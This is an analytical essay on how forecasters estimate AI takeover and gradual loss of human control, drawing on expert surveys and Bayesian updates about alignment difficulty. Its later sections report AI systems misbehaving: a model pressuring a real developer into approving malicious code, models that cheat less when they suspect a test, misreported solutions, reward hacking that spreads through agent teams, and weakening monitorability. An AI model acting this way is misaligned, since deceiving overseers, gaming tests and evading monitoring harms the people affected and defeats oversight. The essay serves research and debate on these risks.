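Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked about both sudden AI takeover and gradual loss of human control. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents were told to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios had happened, with a sixth option for everything else.

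Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in the fast scenario. In another, AI pursues easily measured goals until people permanently lose some of their influence, as in the slow scenario. The third is Christiano's sudden breakdown, in which many influence-seeking systems fail at once. The other two scenarios are war and deliberate misuse.

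The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for every scenario except "other scenarios", which got 20 per cent. But researchers disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one of them gave 70 per cent or more. They also weren't very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

These answers can't show whether estimates of the two dangers rise together, because shares of a fixed total can't all rise at once. When the forecaster in the running example goes from 30 to 70 per cent confidence that alignment is hard, the probability of the slow scenario rises from 13.5 to 19.5 per cent. But its share of the two scenarios' combined probability falls from 57 to 52 per cent, because the probability of the fast scenario rises by a larger factor.

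Shares also produce negative correlations automatically, because each person's shares add up to 100 per cent and a larger share for one option leaves less for the others. With *k* options that all vary equally, the average correlation between two of them is −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.2 for the six options in this survey. A negative correlation between takeover and erosion in these data would therefore be no evidence against a common cause.

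Respondents to the questionnaire also estimated the total probability of an AI catastrophe, and their median answer was 10 per cent. Multiplying each person's shares by their own total would give absolute probabilities, but the published summary doesn't do this. These would still be joint probabilities, which mix beliefs about takeoff speed with beliefs about danger.

### Sceptics who worry about the long run

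In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts in the field. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Rosenberg and Karger (2025) published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

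| Median estimate at the end of the study | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| **AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100** | 20% | 0.12% |
| **AI causes one of a wider set of severe harms within 1,000 years** | 40% | 30% |
| **Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future** | 2045 | 2450 |

The concerned group's estimate for this century was about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate for the next thousand years was only a third higher than theirs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and expected the danger to be spread over many centuries, but they were not optimistic about AI in general.

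This is weaker evidence against a common cause than it seems, because the questions don't separate takeover from erosion. People who gave sudden disaster almost no chance did give slower disasters a substantial one, but the study counted an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or its population or economy collapsed for at least a million years. The wider set of disasters added a halving of the population and very low human well-being. Neither definition covers a future in which people live comfortably but have lost all influence. The question about displacement comes closer to erosion, but a commenter pointed out that it may also cover people who willingly defer to AI advisers that represent their interests.

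Participants in the study also looked for cruxes, which are questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. The concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Such a demonstration would also be evidence about alignment, but the sceptics wanted to see the behaviour in the real world and gave little weight to theoretical arguments that it would occur.

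A discouraging theoretical result about alignment might therefore raise both of a concerned participant's estimates without changing a sceptic's. Concerned participants may see alignment difficulty as a common cause of both outcomes, yet it may explain little of their disagreement with sceptics. FRI lists four long-term disagreements behind that difference. Only one is directly about alignment, which is how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction. The others are when AI will far surpass humans, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

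Eight weeks of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, although each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of its members lowered their estimates, but three attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk, not to anything the sceptics had said. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes, whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

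### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly about control. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers fell into two clusters.

People in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to believe that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 on the statement about switching AI off. On the statement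 that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6 and 3.3.

Experts who think AI is hard to control also tend to worry more about catastrophe, as the common-cause explanation predicts. But none of the nine statements mentions takeoff speed or a gradual loss of control, so we can't tell from the survey whether these experts worry about both scenarios. At least one respondent apparently didn't, and said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI instead of slowly accumulating harms to society.

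Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals will pursue similar means such as self-preservation, were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The influence could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the research.

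In May 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI risk answered two questions that come closer to measuring alignment difficulty. Their median estimates were a 20 per cent chance that the future will be drastically worse because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research, and a 30 per cent chance that it will be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

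The difference between a person's two answers gives some idea of how much they think research would help. One respondent gave 20 and 90 per cent, explaining that technical research was necessary but so was a major effort on many other things. Another gave 26 and 66 per cent, because developers might apply a solution badly, or alignment might be impossible or always reduce performance. Among the 19 respondents whose answers appeared alongside their comments, the correlation between the two answers is about 0.7, which isn't surprising because the same disaster could count under both questions. Neither question specified a takeoff speed, so the survey can't show whether anyone expects the same failure after both fast and slow takeoffs.

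### Estimates for slow and rapid progress

More recent data do compare danger at different speeds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its regular panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

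| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If AI progress is slow** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **If AI progress is rapid** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The scenarios differ in how capable AI is by 2030, which isn't quite the same as takeoff speed, since AI that is only an assistant in 2030 could still go through a fast takeoff in 2040.

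The median expert thinks catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid, whereas the forecaster in the running example starts with nearly equal conditional dangers of 25 and 22.5 per cent. Some of this difference probably comes from the definition of catastrophe, which includes many takeovers but excludes any erosion that leaves most people alive. The panel also explained the effect of speed mainly by the time available to adapt. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would give policymakers and society less time, which could be true however hard alignment is.

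Medians can't show whether the people who worry about slow progress also worry about rapid progress. Suppose three experts put the danger at 1, 2 and 3 per cent if progress is slow. If they answer 5, 10 and 15 per cent for rapid progress, in the same order, the correlation between the two sets of estimates is 1. If they answer 15, 10 and 5 per cent, the correlation is −1, but the medians are still 2 and 10 per cent.

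A larger study has public data that researchers could use to test whether estimates move together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They gave each risk its own probabilities, so raising one did not require lowering another. On average, they gave a 21.5 per cent probability that AI with dangerous capabilities causes a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than in the other surveys.

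One of the study's 24 risks, "loss of human agency and autonomy", resembles gradual loss of human control. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the study, defines it as including cases where people delegate key decisions to AI and end up disempowered. Anyone could check whether the experts who rated this risk highly also rated dangerous capabilities highly. The result would need careful interpretation, because dangerous capabilities include what human criminals might do with AI, and the study didn't ask about takeoff speed or alignment difficulty.

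### Pessimism, colleagues and convenient conclusions

Even if estimates of takeover and erosion rise together, alignment difficulty may not be the reason. Heninger suspected that people answer every question from one general sense of doom. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), gives this some support. In a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters overall. But the difference was especially large for long-run threats from AI, which uniform pessimism wouldn't explain.

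The 24-risk study can be used to measure general pessimism. Some people may tend to give high ratings, which would make ratings of all 24 risks rise together. Environmental harm from data centres has little to do with whether AI pursues the right goals, so it can serve as a comparison. If ratings of dangerous capabilities correlated as strongly with ratings of environmental harm as with ratings of lost human agency, general pessimism would be enough to explain both correlations. A much stronger correlation with lost agency would suggest that something more specific connects it to dangerous capabilities.

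People may also take their estimates from one another. In the 2021 survey with paired questions, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80 per cent on the second question, while those from OpenAI averaged about 21 per cent. Colleagues may persuade each other, but MIRI also attracts people who already think alignment is very hard, and the averages don't distinguish between the two effects. FRI found that, for both of its groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. FRI thinks the more likely reason is that people would treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though they might also want to fit in.

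Estimates of AI risk can change quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long public event at Harvard in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, with Soares as the speaker. The median estimated probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, if development proceeds largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the topic raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

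Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after such a talk, even though the poll was anonymous. Or the newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time. Either way, people who learn about AI risk from the same speaker may raise their estimates of several dangers at once. Their estimates would then be correlated even if nobody had worked out how alignment difficulty leads to each danger.

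Social pressure can also lower estimates. One researcher recalled feeling uneasy when they answered 65 per cent to questions in an August 2020 survey, because they expected respected colleagues to answer 10 per cent. People who give in to this feeling would understate both dangers, which could also make the two estimates correlate.

Gregory Lewis uses the term "suspicious convergence" to warn about conclusions that are too convenient. He imagines an opera lover who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to support the arts and, when asked about human welfare, argues that it is the best way to improve that too. It would be surprising if one option were best for two such different purposes, so the opera lover probably settled on the conclusion first.

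An alignment researcher could be in a similar position. They may have believed that alignment was the most important problem because takeoff would be sudden, and still believed it after being persuaded that takeoff would be slow. Adamczewski's history of the arguments fits this pattern. But opera has no obvious connection with human welfare, while alignment difficulty could plausibly lead to each danger, so it is not suspicious for both estimates to rise when alignment looks harder.

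It would be more suspicious if the two estimates were always equal or always rose by the same amount. A forecaster who thinks the two dangers work differently but always gives them the same number should be able to explain why. In the running example, greater confidence that alignment is hard adds 20 percentage points to the conditional danger of a fast takeoff but only 10 to that of a slow one. With the invented figures for Greenblatt's view, it adds 2 points to the danger of erosion.

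### A survey that could tell these explanations apart

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show how little a single estimate of doom reveals about the reasons for it. They divide the estimate into four conditional probabilities: that AI able to do all human work arrives (p₁), that it takes over decision-making (p₂), that it is misaligned (p₃), and that, if it starts out aligned, it can't correct its goals later (p₄). The total is:

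p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They know of no survey that has asked experts for these components. In one of their illustrations, all four are 50 per cent, which gives a total of 19 per cent. In another, such AI is certain to arrive, takeover and misalignment are each 30 per cent likely, and p₄ is still 50 per cent, which gives 20 per cent. Although these totals are nearly identical, becoming certain that AI would be misaligned would raise the first to 25 per cent and the second to 30.

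Even these four components wouldn't separate sudden takeover from gradual loss of human control, because Growiec and Prettner also count it as a takeover when people voluntarily hand their decisions to AI.

Pairs of estimates can be just as uninformative. The next table compares the forecaster in the running example with two invented colleagues.

| | Forecaster | Colleague who thinks alignment is harder | Gloomier colleague |
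|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence that alignment is hard** | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| **Takeover after a fast takeoff, if hard** | 60% | 60% | 66% |
| **Takeover after a fast takeoff, if easy** | 10% | 10% | 36% |
| **Erosion after a slow takeoff, if hard** | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| **Erosion after a slow takeoff, if easy** | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| **Conditional danger of a fast takeoff** | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| **Conditional danger of a slow takeoff** | 22.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

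Both colleagues give the same estimates, which are higher than the forecaster's. Only one is more worried because of alignment difficulty. The other agrees with the forecaster about difficulty but expects things to go worse whether alignment is hard or easy. Their answers would look the same in a survey that covered only the last two rows.

A better survey would ask each person for seven probabilities:

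- **Difficulty:** the probability that alignment is hard, using one definition for everybody that doesn't mention disaster or a deadline.
- **Speed:** the probability of a fast takeoff if alignment is hard, and again if it is easy, with a fixed cutoff such as two years.
- **Takeover:** the probability of takeover after a fast takeoff, if alignment is hard and if it is easy.
- **Erosion:** the probability of erosion after a slow takeoff, if alignment is hard and if it is easy, counting only the first irreversible loss of control.

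To cover all four combinations of speed and outcome, it would also need questions about AI takeover after a slow takeoff and gradual loss of human control after a fast one.

Conditional questions like these are hard to answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has already used similar ones. In one of its illustrations, a participant puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 25 per cent and the chance of some reassuring event at 20 per cent. Their estimate of catastrophe would fall to 6.2 per cent if the event happened and rise to 29.7 per cent if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. In FRI's work on "conditional trees", experts answer chains of such questions.

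With the seven answers, researchers could recalculate everyone's estimates as if people agreed about difficulty, by replacing each person's probability that alignment is hard with the group's average and keeping that person's other answers. If the correlation between the two conditional dangers then mostly disappeared, disagreement about difficulty would account for most of it. If the correlation stayed about as strong, people like the gloomier colleague would be a likelier explanation. Questions about unrelated dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, would help to measure general pessimism. Participants should answer before they see anyone else's numbers. In the 24-risk study, experts could revise their answers after seeing their peers', which helps to clear up misunderstandings but makes social influence harder to rule out.

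People might still be rationalising, choosing conditional probabilities that add up to a conclusion they already held. An experiment could test this by giving a random half of the participants evidence that alignment is hard, without revealing anything about takeoff speed. If the evidence raised someone's confidence that alignment is hard from 30 to 70 per cent, their earlier answers would predict how much their conditional dangers should rise. The forecaster's should rise by 20 and 10 percentage points, and the gloomier colleague's by 12 and 6. If their estimates for pandemics rose too, the evidence had probably just made them more pessimistic in general.

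Field tried something similar by randomly assigning participants one of four articles, three of which warned about the dangers of advanced technology. The articles hardly changed anyone's views, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. A new experiment would need more persuasive evidence and many more participants. Even measuring a simple correlation takes a fairly large group. With 22 people, as in FRI's study, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.76. With 272 people, the interval is about 0.41 to 0.58.

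## Updating both estimates on new evidence

The forecaster in the running example raised both estimates of danger after reading discouraging research about alignment. To be consistent, they should lower both after encouraging research. This is also a good test of good faith, because someone who raises both estimates whenever alignment looks hard but leaves them alone whenever it looks easy isn't really basing them on alignment difficulty.

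### An update in the other direction

Suppose the forecaster, now 70 per cent confident that alignment is hard, hears that researchers are about to test an AI system's behaviour. The forecaster thinks the system has a 90 per cent chance of passing if alignment is easy and a 45 per cent chance if it is hard. A pass is therefore twice as likely if alignment is easy. The forecaster updates with Bayes' rule:

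new odds of hard = old odds of hard × P(result | hard) / P(result | easy)

The old odds that alignment is hard are 7:3. A pass halves them to 3.5:3, a probability of about 54 per cent. A failure is 5.5 times as likely if alignment is hard (55 per cent, against 10 per cent if it is not), so it raises the odds to 38.5:3, or about 93 per cent. The forecaster's other assumptions stay the same.

| | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
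|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence that alignment is hard** | 70% | 54% | 93% |
| **Conditional danger of a fast takeoff** | 45% | 37% | 56% |
| **Conditional danger of a slow takeoff** | 32.5% | 28% | 38% |
| **Joint probability of the fast scenario** | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| **Joint probability of the slow scenario** | 19.5% | 17% | 23% |

A failure changes the forecaster's confidence more than a pass does, because it is the less expected result. Before the test, the forecaster gives a pass a 58.5 per cent chance. The average of the two possible new confidences, weighted by how likely each result is, is 70 per cent, the same as the confidence before the test. This average always equals the starting confidence, so nobody can reasonably expect a test to make them more worried on average. If one result would raise an estimate, the other has to lower it.

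But the two estimates can move in opposite directions. Someone who thinks people will hand more decisions to AI they can trust, as in the example with the sign reversed, should respond to a pass by lowering their takeover estimate from 45 to 37 per cent and raising their erosion estimate from 28 to almost 30 per cent.

### Can anything refute a pessimist about both scenarios?

A pessimist about both scenarios can seem impossible to refute, because they expect disaster whether AI progress turns out to be fast or slow. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, arguing that a theory can't be tested if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about the systems that come before it. It also says that whenever new evidence seemed to count against their theory, Yudkowsky and Soares replied that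 the theory had always allowed for it. In an appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to dragons that somebody tries to enslave, which will roast their captors once they mature, however quickly or slowly they grew up. Barnett and his co-authors answer that nobody knows whether this is true of dragons, and that developers have made language models more controllable by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them.

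Evidence about alignment can change the pessimist's estimates, but takeoff speed is the wrong evidence for testing them. A slow takeoff can't refute an estimate of the danger *given* a slow takeoff, just as a patient's age can't refute a doctor who thinks a disease is dangerous for both children and adults. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against a pessimist who can't name any result that would lower both estimates. It doesn't apply to the forecaster in the running example, who stated in advance which result would do so and by how much.

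It is harder to judge how much friendly behaviour should count as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think it reveals little about an AI system's goals, because developers trained the system until it seemed friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's behaviour. A coworker who brings in cookies might be planning to poison everyone, they say, but this isn't plausible without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody trained the coworker to seem generous. Barnett and colleagues also give a reason to expect training to work. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, whereas evolution could shape human brains only through genes. They therefore think training is more like bringing up a child than like evolution.

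In the update above, the two sides disagree about how likely friendly behaviour is if alignment is hard. Every friendly system is substantial evidence that alignment is easy if such behaviour is only half as likely when alignment is hard, but very weak evidence if it is almost as likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares can't entirely dismiss the absence of incidents as evidence. They list six kinds of bad behaviour in support of their theory, including a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and chatbots that drove users to delusion. If such incidents are evidence that alignment is hard, their absence must be evidence that it is easy, though possibly much weaker evidence. Suppose a year has a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident if alignment is hard and a 2 per cent chance if it is easy. A year with an incident then multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by five, while a year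 without one divides them by only 1.09. Ten years without an incident, if each were independent evidence, would still lower a forecaster's probability that alignment is hard from 70 to about 50 per cent.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objects that Barnett and colleagues accept only empirical evidence. It is fair to object to ignoring theory when choosing a starting probability, but new observations should still change that probability, whatever it is.

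Optimists should take the same test. Barnett and his co-authors dismiss the six behaviours as rare and more human than alien, but a system can be misaligned without being alien. They think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, so a worse precedent should worry them more.

### An attack during a safety test

One such precedent came in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer unconnected to the test into approving malicious code.

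In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated too, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

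This evidence should raise confidence that alignment is hard, which affects the estimates for both sudden takeover and gradual loss of control. A system that can seize power is more dangerous if it can reason its way to the conclusion that its victims aren't real. A minister who relies on AI advice also has a problem if the system answers questions about harm correctly but doesn't act on those answers.

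Anthropic did raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment that summer, from very low to low. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The rating covers particular models, so it doesn't directly measure how hard it would be to align far more capable ones.

Newer models behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. If training was the cause, the estimates for both sudden takeover and gradual loss of control should fall, but if the models detected the tests, the improvement is hardly evidence for lowering either.

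### Models that suspect a test

In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Within days, a LessWrong user ran a simple experiment, which peralice calls very tentative (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The experiment put models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, then added one line to the instructions stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57 to 53 per cent).

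Fable 5.2 had initially looked very honest. On a wider set of these tests, it cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought the grading software was flagging honest runs by mistake, but a closer look showed that the model had claimed its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. It also exploited a flaw in a programming task that wasn't designed as a trap.

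Anthropic looked for signs of the same problem inside the model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge scored them. The model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had already warned in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that such awareness might be more common than it believed.

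Passing a test is weaker evidence that alignment is easy if a badly aligned system can recognise the test. In the running example, if alignment is easy, the system has good goals and passes 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it suspects a test. If alignment is hard, it passes 45 per cent of the time when it suspects nothing. But suppose a badly aligned system that recognises the test behaves well until it is over, and so passes 85 per cent of the time. A pass is then only 1.06 times as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. The forecaster's confidence in "hard" falls from 70 to 69 per cent, rather than to 54 per cent as it would if the system suspected nothing. Neither conditional danger falls by as much as one percentage point.

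More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. If a system passes the first test because it recognises it as a test, it will probably pass the next hundred for the same reason, so the forecaster shouldn't count them as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

Bad behaviour in a suspected test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. One could object that a model that believes its victims are simulated is doing no more harm than a person playing a violent video game, but Mythos 5's reasons for believing this were invalid. A forecaster can therefore reasonably respond more to a failed test than to a passed one, but should still say what good behaviour would persuade them. For example, a model that rarely cheated, and cheated no more often when it had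 no reason to suspect a test, would be much better evidence than Fable 5.2's low cheating rate.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in the new model remains low. This is compatible with alignment being hard, because a model can be badly aligned without being able to do catastrophic damage.

Watching models in real use could provide evidence that tests can't, but this is also getting harder. AI systems are now commonly used to review other systems' actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved. Weaker monitoring makes bad goals harder to find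 and correct, though it doesn't show that a system has them. This matters both for sudden takeover, where engineers may have only weeks to catch a dangerous system, and for gradual loss of control, where officials may have relied on one for years.

### AI that does alignment research

The year's evidence also includes some good news. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten problems, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results. Their best methods reduced all ten problems without much loss of general ability. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and on models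 up to 4.7 times as large.

The study also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

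In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is a small example of one generation of AI helping to align the next.

If difficulty means the amount of work alignment takes, these results should lower confidence that alignment is hard, and therefore lower both estimates. But every problem in the study came with a benchmark or an automated audit, and the hard part may be getting AI to behave when people can't check its work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI could produce convincing alignment research with serious errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice. People would then be wrongly confident that the next system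 was aligned, even though nobody had sabotaged the research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 runs, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

A forecaster might therefore decide that the study's results are 1.3 times as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. That would lower their confidence that alignment is hard from 70 to 64 per cent. Their estimates of the two conditional dangers would fall from 45 to 42 per cent and from 32.5 to 31 per cent.

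### Teams of agents

Three other studies from late 2026 are mainly relevant to the gradual loss of human control. They examined groups of AI agents, which companies and ministries could come to depend on during a slow takeoff. If groups behave worse than their members do individually, people could lose influence over an institution even though every AI system in it passed its tests.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test. The agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. In the main setting, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared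 with 2 per cent of the rest.

Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. Warnings worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so training may be able to prevent the problem. But Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

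AI teams can also neglect safety without any agent cheating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. Software built by a team of one manager and eight programmers caught a smaller share of cases than software built by a single agent. The difference was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points.

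In the sepsis task, agents in teams tested the finished software less often, and tried to fix harm less often when they found it. These differences accounted for about 84 per cent of the safety gap, but much less on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent with the authority to fix anything unsafe. The study used only Claude models.

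*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person. Its 77 scenarios included researchers sharing a computing budget and patients competing for appointments at a full clinic. In the budget scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent when one agent served everybody. This is relevant to Duvenaud's doubt about whether loyal AI representatives would solve collective problems, because the agents worked for their own users and still produced a worse outcome for the group. But at the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3.

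None of these experiments involved people losing power, and all three found remedies that were fairly easy to apply. They also provide less evidence about how hard it is to align one system than about what happens when many systems work together. A forecaster who finds them worrying should therefore change the probabilities of erosion instead of the probability that alignment is hard. Suppose the forecaster is 70 per cent confident that alignment is hard, and raises the probability of erosion after a slow takeoff with easy alignment from 0.15 to 0.2. The estimated danger given a slow takeoff then rises from 32.5 to 34 per cent, while the estimate for a fast takeoff stays at 45 per cent. Future news about alignment difficulty will also affect the slow estimate less, because the gap between the probabilities of erosion under hard and easy alignment has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.2.

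### Common errors

The easiest error is to update in only one direction. A pessimist might raise both estimates after the attack on the developer and then dismiss the automated alignment research as irrelevant. An optimist might do the reverse. Forecasters can catch this by recording their changes and by writing down, before each result, what they would conclude from either outcome. Several increases in a row may just reflect a year of bad news. But if a forecaster expects the next piece of news to raise their estimate on average, they should raise it now.

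Another error is changing the meaning of "hard" between updates. Someone might say that fixing flattery in a small model is irrelevant because the real problem is superintelligence, then a month later cite a flattering chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard. A person making this error counts evidence from the same kind of system only when it behaves badly. Good behaviour can deserve less weight than bad behaviour if the model may have suspected it was being tested, but that reason doesn't apply to small models that fail to recognise tests.

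Forecasters also change estimates that the evidence shouldn't affect. The clinic study is no reason to expect a sudden takeover, and better defences against AI that breaks into computers do little to prevent erosion. Evidence about takeoff speed should change only the joint probabilities, unless it is linked to difficulty. Forecasters can find this error by checking which number in the formula has changed. If only the confidence that alignment is hard has changed, the forecaster in the running example should move the conditional danger of a fast takeoff twice as far as that of a slow one.
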